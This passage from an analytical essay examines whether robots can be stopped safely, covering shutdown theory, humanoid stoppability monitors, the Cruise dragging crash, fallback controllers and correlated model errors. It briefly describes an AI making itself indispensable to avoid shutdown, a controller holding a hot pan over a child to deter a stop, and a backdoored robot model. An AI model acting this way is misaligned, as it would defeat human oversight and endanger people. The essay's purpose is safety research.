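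The stepwise baseline treats switching the agent off at the present moment as the harmless alternative, as a universal emergency stop does. Krakovna and colleagues found a problem with this baseline when the agent is driving a car on a winding road, because doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. They suggest following the road as a better default for this case, but say that such a default is hard to define independently of the task. Their conclusion is very close to premise 2, though they were not studying emergency stops.

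Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, regard inaction as safe for a cleaning robot but potentially disastrous in any task that needs continuous control. Experts could design a safe default for each such task, but this takes time and isn't always feasible, and they call the general problem open. *Low impact agency* (2023) extends the problem to any task that requires a sequence of actions and becomes harmful if interrupted. By that criterion, even a cleaning robot is sometimes unsafe to stop, for instance when it has wetted the stairs and not yet dried them.

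Theories of shutdown concern a different question, whether an AI will let people switch it off. Some researchers study this by assuming that being off is harmless. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the off action leads from any state to an empty state where the reward is zero for ever. That is a reasonable simplification for studying resistance to shutdown, but it excludes cases like the pan of oil, where being off can cause harm. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) does not make this assumption. It defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because people may want different shutdown behaviour in different circumstances.

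Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turn harmlessness into a condition that the AI has to meet. They set zero as a neutral level of benefit to the user. Let U be the benefit under the AI's actual behaviour, and U₀ the benefit if it shuts down. They require three things:

- The AI is obedient, meaning that it always shuts down when asked.
- The user is vigilant, meaning that the user asks for a shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse in expectation.
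- The AI is cautious, meaning that the expected value of U₀ is at least zero.

From these they prove that the AI benefits the user on average:

E[U] ≥ E[U₀] ≥ 0

The first inequality follows from obedience and vigilance. Whenever shutting down is the better option, the user asks for it and the AI complies, so the result is at least as good as always shutting down. The second inequality is the assumption of caution. Without it, the proof shows only that the AI does at least as well as a shutdown, and a shutdown might be very bad. An AI could exploit this by making itself so indispensable that no sensible user would switch it off.

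Caution constrains only the average outcome, so it is a weaker requirement than a safe state at every stop. Suppose a robot does one unit of good before each stop, and one stop in a thousand causes 500 units of harm. The average is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 units of good per stop, so the robot counts as cautious. Carey and Everitt also note that pulling the plug may be dangerous for an advanced system, such as one in charge of an electricity network. Ideally, they write, shutdown would end the system's influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user, but a responsible handover requires the system to act.

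### What a stopped robot leaves behind

Doing nothing fails in three kinds of situation. In the first, the robot has started a process that continues without it. If someone stops the robot after it has lit the hob, the hob stays on whether the robot freezes, retreats, loses power or lets go of the spoon. Lindner and colleagues repeat an example in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind then knocks over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. These cases are worse for the single-state approach than the shelf or the iron, because no posture of the robot is safe. Something else in the room has to change, though the robot need not be what changes it. A very simple device that switches the hob off when it loses contact with the robot would solve the problem.

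People may also have come to rely on the robot. The frail man has shifted his weight onto its arm, and he would not have tried to stand up without it. Reliance can build up over months too. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, so that a dangerously capable one would switch itself off. Conitzer wants the shutdown to be graceful and quick, and he worries that an AI might work well for so long that people become extremely dependent on it before it succeeds in being shut down. He suggests they might return to an older system if the damage is not too immediate. How soon the harm occurs matters for a household robot as well. If it stops reminding someone to take their tablets, a relative has hours to step in, but nobody would have time to help the man leaning on its arm.

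Finally, the robot may be holding back a hazard that it did not create, as with the lid on the burning pan. A machine that takes vases off a conveyor belt is another example, because the belt keeps moving after the machine stops. In these cases, the comparison with a world in which the robot never started gives the wrong answer. The pan might have burned anyway without the robot, so by that measure a robot that lifts the lid and walks away has done no harm, even though most people would call that stop unsafe.

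### How often freezing would be good enough

All of these cases could be rare. Much of the work people want from a robot at home or in a factory, such as folding shirts, sorting parts, wiping tables and putting away toys, involves little energy. If the robot freezes while holding a sock, someone can take it out of the robot's hand. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* would call this "safe noncompletion", the term it uses for an unfinished delivery that ends in a stable state without harm. The SafeCasa results also suggest that stopping is usually safe, at least in kitchens, because drops and collisions mostly need movement. They are weaker evidence about slow hazards, such as heat building up in a cloth, which a short simulated run may not reveal.

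Stored energy is a rough guide to which tasks are the exceptions. A litre of frying oil weighs about 0.9 kg and gains roughly 9 joules if it falls one metre, but it gives off about 250,000 joules in cooling from 180 °C to 40 °C. The heat makes the oil dangerous, but a robot that limits only speed and force will treat the pan much like a pan of cold water. Besides hot things, the exceptions include blades, heavy objects held high, live electrical parts and the weight of a person. A manufacturer could list these categories fairly easily, but the list of things in them is much longer. Some hazards, such as a tap running into a blocked sink, also involve hardly any stored energy.

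A second objection is that the manufacturer could use a library of perhaps ten or twenty safe states instead of one for everything. This is plausible for current robots. According to *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, today's demonstrations generally involve bounded sets of tasks, finite libraries of skills, short deployments or controlled settings. If a robot has fifty skills, engineers can attach a stopping state to each one, such as lifting the iron, keeping hold of the person or lowering the box.

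This works less well once the robot combines its skills freely. "Press down on a handle" may be a single skill that covers both the iron and the lid. Earlier skills can also leave duties behind, so a robot stopped while chopping carrots may have left the hob on ten minutes earlier. The library would have to track these unfinished tasks, which makes it similar to the abort plans in "Ways to prepare the stop before it is needed". Like any rule, it also needs a default for cases it doesn't otherwise cover. The natural choice is to hold still, and whether the robot can tell when that is acceptable is covered in "Whether the stop depends on the competence that is distrusted".

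It remains true that no single state is safe for every task, but both objections challenge how much this matters in practice. Suppose that someone stops a robot once a week, and that freezing would do harm in 2% of those stops. Each robot would then have about one harmful stop a year, which few families would accept. If the share were 0.01%, each robot would have one harmful stop in about 190 years, and freezing might be a good default, depending on how bad the rare cases are. These numbers are invented, but the dispute depends on how often freezing does harm, which someone could measure.

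The existing benchmarks were not designed to measure it. IS-Bench consists of scenarios that contain hazards, so its share of dangerous moments is weak evidence of how common they are on an ordinary day. The same is true of the SafeCasa dataset, which deliberately covers every combination of safe or unsafe and successful or failed runs. *SafeStage* (2026) comes closest to testing freezing. For tasks in which the danger lies in the final state, it holds the robot's pose fixed for five seconds after the task succeeds and checks whether the scene is still safe. Five seconds is long enough for a badly placed cup to fall over, but probably too short for a blanket to catch fire. *SafeStage* also tests stops only at the end of a task.

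A better study would record robots doing ordinary work over many weeks and select moments at which a robot might have to stop. For each moment, assessors would judge whether freezing would be tolerable for a minute, ten minutes and an hour, with and without an adult nearby. They would then add other stopping states to the library one at a time and see how many more cases each one covers. The library is a good answer to premise 2 if five or six states handle nearly everything and the remaining cases are mild, but not if each new state covers only a little more and the remaining cases include hot oil next to children. Researchers could start in simulation by interrupting IS-Bench tasks after every step and checking which final-state conditions fail.

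The study should include real stops as well as random moments, because people are more likely to press a stop button when the robot is near a child or holding something dangerous. Hazardous moments therefore probably make up a larger share of stops than of working time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one stop in a thousand does harm, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 representative stops, none of them harmful. A new software version that lets the robot cook would change the mix of tasks, so the earlier stops would no longer be representative.

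## Why reaching a safe state can take skill

Premise 3 is that reaching a safe state often takes skilled action and an understanding of the context. The best measurements concern getting a two-legged robot to stand still on command, which is hard even though it is a simpler job than putting down a pan of oil.

### Why a humanoid needs power to stop

A standing humanoid is a tall weight on two small feet. Its motors hold the knees and hips against gravity, and small corrections at the ankles keep its centre of mass above the feet. The feet can push on the floor but cannot pull on it, which limits how far the ankles can correct a lean. If the power goes off, the knees fold. Even with locked knees, the robot would topple, because a small lean makes itself larger. For a robot that pivots at the ankles, with its mass treated as a single point at height h, the lean grows roughly as:

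lean after t seconds = starting lean × cosh(t / √(h/g))

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, which soon grows almost exponentially. With h = 0.7 m, √(h/g) is about 0.27 seconds, and a 1-degree lean grows to about 21 degrees in one second.

A walking robot must also lose its forward speed, and locking its joints does not do that. In the same simplified model, a robot moving at speed v comes to rest if it plants a foot v√(h/g) ahead of its centre of mass. That distance is 27 cm at 1 m/s and 80 cm at 3 m/s, and a small humanoid would probably need several steps to stop from the higher speed. The right movement also depends on where the robot is in its stride. *Emergent stop for humanoid robots* (Tanaka, Takubo and colleagues, 2006) treats the stop as a change of gait and adjusts the size of the change to the timing of the stop command.

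Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall of a humanoid weighing about 150 pounds (68 kg) can be worse than whatever prompted the stop. A robot with a broad wheeled base and brakes in its arm joints does not have this problem. So whether premise 3 holds for balance depends on the machine, and a manufacturer can avoid the problem by choosing a different body.

### Stoppability

A humanoid robot's emergency stop can fail if it requires a manoeuvre. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (March 2026), Yifan Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens try to predict when it will fail. They treat the stop as a reach-avoid problem, in which a controller has to reach one set of states while avoiding another.

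Let K be the states in which the robot is balanced, has not collided with anything and keeps its joints within their limits. Let G be the part of K in which the robot has reached its final stance, upright with both feet on the ground and its arms in a default posture. The stoppability of a state x is then:

V(x) = Pr( the robot reaches G at some time T ≤ T_max and stays in K from time 0 to T, given that the fallback takes over in x )

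T_max is the time limit for the stop. A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least α, a threshold that someone has to choose. Suppose three in every hundred stops from some state would fail, so V(x) = 0.97. The state is stoppable if the manufacturer sets α at 0.95, but not if it sets α at 0.99.

Stoppability, unlike membership of a controlled invariant set, depends on one particular fallback controller, so a better fallback makes more states stoppable. The definition also allows for chance events, such as a foot slipping, and requires the robot to act safely while it is reaching the safe state. A robot that knocks someone over before settling into a perfect stance therefore fails.

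### How often the stop would fail

Sun and colleagues tested this on a Unitree G1 humanoid, which has 29 powered joints. The robot's only task was to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and release it. They trained the fallback separately to bring the robot to its final stance from any starting position. The fallback received no information about the surroundings.

To find out which moments were stoppable, the researchers reset a simulator to a moment in the task, ran the fallback and recorded whether it succeeded. They also recorded 40 runs on a real robot and replayed moments from them in simulation. During these runs, an augmented-reality headset overlaid a virtual scene on the real one, so the researchers could check for collisions in the simulator without letting the robot hit anything.

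The stop failed from about 28% of states sampled evenly over time in the simulated task, and from about 35% of states logged from the real robot. So if someone had pressed the button at a random moment in this task, the stop would have failed more than a quarter of the time.

Most of the danger arose while the robot was picking up or placing the object. The predicted risk was low during steady walking, even though one might expect a two-legged robot to be most vulnerable then. Sun and colleagues explain that in a typical failure, the legs stayed in place and the upper body hit something during the stop. For instance, an arm moving to the default posture could strike the cart because the fallback did not take the cart into account.

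The 28% figure counts any collision as a failure, including a light knock against a cart, so it is a poor measure of injuries. On the other hand, neither K nor G covers the object in the robot's hands, so a robot could drop its load, reach the final stance and pass. If it were holding a pan of hot oil, moving its arms to a default posture could spill the oil, and the simulator would still record a successful stop. The result also applies to a fallback without vision, and one with a camera and a map of nearby obstacles would probably do better.

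### Predicting whether a stop will work

The simulated stops were used to train a monitor, a neural network that estimates stoppability while the robot works. The monitor can trigger the fallback before the robot enters a state from which a stop would fail. Most states are easy to classify, so random examples provide little information about the boundary between stoppable and unstoppable states. The training method, PRISM, starts with three runs of the task and adds three more in each round, sampling more densely where the current monitor makes mistakes. With about 7,300 examples, the monitor recognised 87.9% of the unstoppable states. A monitor trained on about the same number of evenly spaced examples recognised 78.3%, and one trained on about 12,600 of them recognised 89.2%.

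A monitor can also be made more or less cautious. Sun and colleagues measured the trade-off on a simulated test set with equal numbers of stoppable and unstoppable states. The last two columns below apply their rates to 1,000 moments, of which 280 are unstoppable, the same proportion as in the task.

| Setting | Unstoppable states caught | Stoppable states recognised | Missed dangers per 1,000 moments | False alarms per 1,000 moments |
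|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 99.4% | 62.1% | 2 | 273 |
| Cautious | 96.5% | 88.3% | 10 | 84 |
| Balanced | 94.1% | 93.6% | 17 | 46 |
| Least cautious | 81.5% | 98.9% | 52 | 8 |

At the most cautious setting, the monitor would flag more than half of all moments, including false alarms. Even a perfect monitor would flag 28% of them, concentrated in the picking and placing that the robot is there to do. With this fallback, a robot that never left the stoppable states probably could not finish the job. A monitor can detect that problem, but solving it requires a better fallback or a different way of doing the task. For states that are already unstoppable, Sun and colleagues suggest another controller that first steers the robot back to a stoppable state. This would slow the stop and make it depend on another skill.

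On five runs of the physical robot that were not used in training, the monitor caught 94.1% of the unstoppable states and recognised 70.0% of the stoppable ones. Its answers were again scored against simulated stops that started from the robot's logged states. The test shows that the monitor works on real sensor data, but not that real stops turn out as the simulator predicts.

Floors could be one source of disagreement. In simulation, changing the stiffness or damping of the joints made almost no difference to the monitor. Raising the ground friction, however, reduced the share of unstoppable states that it detected from 88.8% to 74.7%, and increased the share of states that were unstoppable from 30.5% to 36.8%. A foot loses some energy when it slips slightly. On a grippier floor it sticks, and a robot that brakes hard can tip over the edge of its foot. So balance does matter, and a household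 robot that walks from tiles onto a rubber mat might need a different estimate of whether it can stop.

### The claim to reach safety integrity level 2

Under IEC 61508, the general standard that defines safety integrity levels, catching more than 99% of unstoppable states is not enough to meet the risk-reduction requirements of level 2, a grade that industry uses for protective functions. Sun and colleagues argue that it is enough, which would already make a learned monitor nearly as acceptable as conventional safety equipment.

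The standard sets two numerical targets for level 2, depending on how often the function has to act. A function needed no more than once a year must fail fewer than 1 in 100 times when it is needed. For a function needed more often, the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours. A miss rate of 0.6% meets the first target, but a robot that picks and places objects all day would need its monitor far more than once a year, so the hourly limit would apply.

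Suppose the robot needs the monitor once an hour. The monitor would miss about six dangers in every thousand hours, or 6,000 per million hours. Most misses would do no harm, because a missed danger matters only if the robot has to stop at that moment. But even if only one miss in a hundred caused a dangerous failure, the rate of dangerous failures would be about 60 times the limit.

The 99.4% figure also comes from simulation. On data from the physical robot, the monitor missed 5.9% of the unstoppable states, too many even for the first target. More fundamentally, a safety integrity level applies to the whole protective function, including the sensors, the computer and the fallback, and to how engineers developed them. A classifier's accuracy is only one part of that, because the fallback could still drive an arm into the cart after an accurate warning.

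### Balance as a general skill

A monitor trained on one task might be no use for the next. Sun and colleagues restrict their work to a known task and environment because they consider safety behaviours "highly context dependent". That claim is close to premise 2, and the restriction would be a serious limitation for a general-purpose robot.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (September 2026) suggests that part of the problem is more general. Its system, Safe-Stop, combines a learned stopping controller with two networks that estimate whether a stop will work. One learns from the outcomes of stops. The other learns from a Hamilton–Jacobi calculation, which works backwards from safe and failed states to find the states from which recovery is possible. The robot attempts the stop only if both estimates are favourable. The controller and the estimates do not depend on what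 the robot was doing before, and they carry over to different tasks without retraining.

If either estimate is unfavourable, Safe-Stop lets the robot fall in a controlled way. It switches the motors to damping, so the joints resist movement but do not hold a position, and the robot sinks to the floor more gently than it would without power. This gives Safe-Stop a fallback for states from which the robot cannot reach a safe standstill.

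Robots can also learn to fall better. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to recognise, from body tilt and joint movement alone, when a G1 could no longer avoid falling. The network raised a false alarm in 0.06% of stable states and gave 0.41 seconds' warning before impact. A second controller then took over, usually lowering the pelvis so that the lower body landed first. In tests on the real robot, it braced with the elbows and turned the hands away from the floor.

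Over more than 5,000 simulated falls, the peak contact force averaged 1,279 newtons with the falling controller, 3,138 with damping alone, and 4,036 when the walking controller kept running. The improvement was smaller on the physical robot, where the peak impulse was 22% lower than with damping. Like Safe-Stop, the falling controller transferred to new circumstances. Meng and colleagues used it unchanged with a walking controller that had a very different gait, and it halved the peak contact force compared with damping, though they had to retrain the network that predicts falls.

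*CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently* (Lindahl, 2025) describes robots that run a few steps to regain their balance after a push. Their control system, BFM-Zero, also lets them box, dance and dribble a ball.

Balance should transfer across tasks because the same mechanics governs a robot whether it is carrying laundry or sorting parts, and sensors inside its body measure most of what matters. A simulator can also produce thousands of falls and label each one without anybody defining what harm means in a particular kitchen. But SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, and Meng and colleagues say that stairs and ledges would require vision. Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, note that earlier end-to-end controllers for fall safety learned without vision, often on flat terrain. SafeFall's training also varied the robot's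 mass by only up to 3 kg, which covers a full pan but not a frail man leaning on the robot's arm.

None of this teaches a robot to avoid harming what is around it. SafeFall's training penalised impacts on the robot's own head and hands 2,000 times as heavily as impacts on its torso, because those parts are fragile and expensive. Nothing in the reward represented a person, so the training would not discourage a robot from throwing out its arms to protect its head, even though it might hit a child standing beside it.

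Some care for the surroundings, such as avoiding obstacles, could become as general as balance. To avoid hitting a cart, a fallback needs to know where solid things are, and a depth camera can measure that in any room. Putting down hot oil also requires knowing what things are, which distance measurements do not show. The humanoid experiments strongly support premise 3 for balance and simple obstacles, but they do not test stops like this one, which are the premise's most important case.

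### A car that could stop but misjudged what it had hit

A car is easy to control physically because it does not need to balance, but it can still fail to reach a safe state if it misjudges its surroundings. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, but struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and ran over her with a front wheel. It stopped after 1.78 seconds, with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

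Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, explains how the software chose what to do after a collision. In many cases the car would pull out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. This is a predefined rule of the kind described in "What makes a state safe, and what it means to fix it in advance". The rule called for an emergency stop after a frontal collision, which would have suited the crash that led to the recall, but the car classified that impact as a side collision and applied the wrong part of the rule.

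The engineering firm Exponent traced the mistake in a root-cause analysis that Cruise (2024) released together with a law firm's investigation. It identified several misjudgements:

- **Where the pedestrian was.** To locate the impact, the software used the objects it had been tracking just before. The car's laser sensors could see only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the neighbouring lane, so the software placed her at the car's side.
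- **Where the car was.** It had already stopped in the outermost lane, where a pull-over was supposed to end. The map had the edge of that lane wrongly labelled, so the software judged the position unacceptable and moved on.
- **What was under the car.** A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs, but did not classify or track them.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It also concluded that failing to identify the woman consistently as a person did not affect the car's response, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. The decisive error was about her position. The car needed only to detect that something solid was in front of it or beneath it to have enough information to stay still.

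These accounts are not independent of the company. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends assuming that the commissioned reports present the most favourable picture possible. The findings about the pull-over are still credible because they count against Cruise and agree with its recall report. The recall covered 950 copies of the driving software. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary if it had been running the corrected version.

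A much cruder check, which did not depend on detecting a person, ended the dragging. The woman's legs impeded the left rear wheel, so its rotation no longer matched that of the others, and the car slowed to a halt because it could not move properly. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

The crash supports premise 3 only with a qualification. The car lacked the understanding needed to pull over safely, but it had already stopped and could have stayed there without that understanding. The harm came from trying to pull over. Staying put also has drawbacks, though. Stationary Cruise taxis had blocked streets before, and Koopman suspects that criticism of those incidents influenced the decision to move so quickly.

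Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argues that waiting for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to move could have prevented the dragging. Staff in Arizona were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. A stationary car can usually wait those few seconds safely, but a humanoid that is losing its balance can't, because SafeFall's warning comes less than half a second before the robot hits the floor.

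## Whether the stop depends on the competence that is distrusted

Premise 4 is that only the controller being stopped, or something equally hard to trust, has the competence to reach a safe state. Premise 5 is that people call for a stop exactly when they distrust that controller. These premises are not enough for the argument, because both can be true and the stop can still work if it relies on a different ability of the robot from the one people have lost confidence in.

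### Kinds of competence and kinds of distrust

To put down a pan of hot oil, a robot needs the motor skill to stay upright and keep the pan level. It also needs to understand the situation, for example that the oil is hot and that a child is walking closer. Finally, it has to choose goals, such as putting the child's safety ahead of cooking dinner.

Some designs put these abilities in separate programs. Sinha and colleagues describe robots in which a high-level planner handles meaning and instructions, while lower-level controllers ensure the body can carry out the plan. An engineer could stop such a planner and leave the balance controller running. However, a mismatch between the programs in timing, or in how they represent the world, can cause unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone. A vision-language-action model learns much of this together in one network, so an engineer has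 no obvious way to stop the planning alone.

People may distrust a controller because it has malfunctioned, judges badly in an unfamiliar setting, has bad aims, or is under an attacker's control. The table shows which abilities a fallback could still rely on in each case.

| Reason for distrust | Motor skill | Understanding of the situation | Choice of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction, such as a crashed planner | Sound if it runs separately | Missing | Missing |
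| Poor judgement in an unfamiliar setting | Usually sound | In doubt | Sound, but applied to a mistaken picture |
| Bad aims | Sound | Sound, but the controller may misreport it | In doubt |
| Capture by an attacker | Sound unless the attacker can command the motors | In doubt if the attacker can alter the camera images | In doubt |

### Where the argument holds and where it equivocates

The argument's equivocation is clearest when a robot has bad aims. Suppose a humanoid is walking towards someone because its planner is pursuing a harmful goal. The robot needs a learned balance controller to halt without falling, so premise 4 seems true. Premise 5 is also true, because people distrust the robot. But they distrust its choice of goals, while halting requires motor skill. The balance controller does not decide where to walk, so engineers can cut off the planner and keep the robot on its feet,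 much as the Safe-Stop system halts a humanoid without using information about its task.

Misbehaviour can also arise outside the planner. In one of Sinha and colleagues' examples, a robot correctly plans to pick up a bag of crisps but crushes it by gripping too hard. A controller with bad aims could also make the stop dangerous in advance, for instance by holding the pan above the child so that nobody dares to press the button. Preventing that would require limits on where the controller may move the pan, as well as a sound fallback.

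Whether a fallback can resist an attacker depends on how the attacker got in. A deceptive request, like the film dialogue that misled the robot dog, works through language, so it cannot influence a fallback that accepts no language instructions. Sinha and colleagues point out that many robot models are too large to run on the robot and depend on a remote data centre, which lets an attacker send movement commands over the connection. A fallback on board can ignore that connection. Sinha and colleagues also describe an attacker who edits warning signs out of the camera images, which would also mislead a fallback that uses the same images.

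A malfunction is the case engineers know best. Separate hardware can keep the balance controller running when the planner crashes, but the fallback then needs another source of information about the room. It could use the planner's last record of the scene, but that goes out of date as soon as the child moves.

The argument is strongest in unfamiliar settings. Suppose the robot learned mainly in kitchens with gas hobs, and its new owners have a black glass hob set level with the worktop. The hob is still on, but the robot mistakes it for a clear surface and carries the oil towards it, where the oil could overheat and catch fire. A parent notices and presses the stop button. The fallback now has to find a surface for the pan, and if it learned from similar kitchens, it may choose the same hob. Both premises then concern the same ability, which is understanding the situation.

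### Taking over a task midway

One way to build a fallback is to train the robot's own network not to carry out certain tasks. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training still works after a task has begun. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, on simulated tabletop tasks. The unedited model began a task the researchers had prohibited, and an edited version then took over, either shortly after the gripper first closed or about halfway between that point and the end of the task.

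Some of the edited versions refused a task when they controlled the robot from the start but completed it if they took over partway through. One had learned to return the arm to its home position instead of doing a prohibited task. It never switched on a stove when it was in control from the start, but it switched the stove on in 97.5% of early takeovers and in every halfway takeover. With another prohibited task, placing a wine bottle on a rack, the same version never placed the bottle, so it would have got a perfect score on a test that checked only for task completion. However, 65% of its halfway takeovers led to a physical incident, a category that covers dropped and fallen objects.

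Liu and colleagues then trained a fallback that holds still. In recordings of each prohibited task, they replaced the action at every moment with a command to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it was. They trained the network on these altered recordings and on unaltered recordings of permitted tasks. After a takeover, the unedited model completed the prohibited tasks in 99.7% of runs, while the holding version completed them in 1.3%, with no recorded incidents. The version that returned to its home position completed them in 11.6% of runs on average, with incidents in 4.1%. The holding fallback reduced success on permitted tasks by at most 2.3 percentage points.

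The test covered eleven tasks, each with two takeover points and up to 40 runs per point, for at most 880 runs. Seeing no incidents in that many runs is still compatible with a true incident rate of about one in 300.

The effect of the holding examples depended heavily on which moments of the task they came from. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues used only examples from before the gripper first closed. The network still refused the task from the start, but it completed about 99% of the tasks it took over. When they spread the same number of examples over the whole task, completion fell to 0.6%. Whether the network stopped therefore depended on the stages at which it had practised holding. This is a serious problem for a general-purpose controller, because someone may interrupt it in the middle of a task that nobody has recorded.

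The experiment covers only tasks for which holding still was already known to be safe. Before training, Liu and colleagues tried a scripted hold, a fixed command that involves no learning, from the takeover states. They kept only the tasks in which it prevented both completion and physical incidents, so a task like ironing, where holding still does harm, would have failed the check. They leave responses such as putting an object down or withdrawing from contact to future work. The trained network also has no stop button. It holds when given a prohibited task, so a permitted task that has gone wrong would not trigger the hold.

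The scripted hold also worked better than the trained one. In a longer test on four bowl-placing tasks, the robot never completed the task under the scripted hold, and its gripper was still touching the bowl at the end of every run. Under the trained network, the robot completed the task in 9.4% of runs, and its gripper was still touching the bowl at the end of 83.1%. This is evidence against premise 4 for these tasks, because a command that doesn't depend on understanding the scene stopped the robot more reliably than the network did.

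The fallback is also part of the same network as the behaviour it stops. If unusual lighting makes the network misread a scene, it may also fail to hold when it should. Liu and colleagues tested three of the tasks with reworded instructions and with warmer image colours, and recorded no completions, but those runs began at the start of the task, not midway.

The researchers also tested a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker had trained into the model. When a particular box was in view, the model carried it to a place the attacker had chosen. The compromised model did this in 87.5% of takeovers, and the version trained to hold never did. But they trained that version on recordings of the attack, which the owner of a hacked robot would not have. An attacker who can retrain the network could also remove the fallback.

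### A second AI as the fallback

A separate AI would avoid some of these problems. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* recommends that a safeguard share no parameters, training objectives or optimisation procedures with the model it guards, and as little training data as possible. Its example is a robot carrying a hot pan when a child enters its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan in its hand. In the proposed design, the safeguard keeps the pan 1 metre from the child, instead of the 0.3 metres it would require if collision were the only risk, and the robot slows down and takes the pan to a surface further away. The safeguard has to recognise the child and the pan, and that the pan is hot.

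Using one AI to check another leads to a regress. If safeguards have to be "safety generalists", as Sinha and colleagues expect, the second AI could also misjudge an unfamiliar kitchen. A third AI could check the second, but it would need the same breadth and could make the same mistake.

In practice, engineers could accept two imperfect systems if they rarely fail together. Suppose the controller fails once in 1,000 tasks and the fallback fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail in one task in 100,000:

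1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Now suppose that 10% of the controller's failures also disable the fallback, for instance because steam has covered a camera that both use. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The fallback still fails once in 100 demands in the remaining 90% of cases:

1/1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109, or about 1 in 9,200

The table shows what happens with a different share of common-cause failures or a much better fallback.

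| Controller failures that also disable the fallback | Fallback otherwise fails 1 in 100 times | Fallback otherwise fails 1 in 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 99,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the share is 10%, making the fallback a hundred times more reliable hardly helps. Cutting the share to 1% makes joint failures more than five times rarer, even with the original fallback. A manufacturer that tests the two systems separately would not discover the share.

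### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Most recent measurements of shared errors come from language models that answer questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared 15 models that judged whether claims were true. They express the rate at which two models accept the same false claim as:

joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

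Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the rates are 10% and 5%, independent models would both be wrong on 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for the models' answers, both would be wrong on 2.1%.

The correlation matters even more when failures are rare. If a controller fails once in 1,000 tasks and its fallback fails once in 100, a correlation of only 0.03 between their failures raises the joint failure rate about tenfold, to roughly the level of the 10% case above.

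Getting the second model from another developer may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity and found that errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower, 8.9% against 9.8%. On average, the second model disagreed with only about two fifths of the better model's errors.

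Larger groups of models also make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. By a standard statistical measure, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included items that had divided them.

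That explanation is less plausible for mathematics. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, whereas a statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted that they would all fail on 2.3%. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, there were none that every model failed, but when models had to write their own answers to the same questions, all of those tested failed on 12.7%. With dozens of models and a few options per question, at least one model will usually pick the right answer by luck. A robot deciding where to put a pan has no list of options, so the written answers are probably the better comparison.

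Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. It also found two models from different companies that gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question both got wrong, although no public information linked the two. A manufacturer that chose those models for diversity would have gained almost nothing.

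Redundancy can still be worthwhile when errors are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification. They tested 48 AI-written programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Even so, a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and the vote produced no failures for 68% of the possible groups of three. They traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A robot's controller and fallback could share a fault in the same way if both follow an ambiguous instruction such as "put it somewhere safe".

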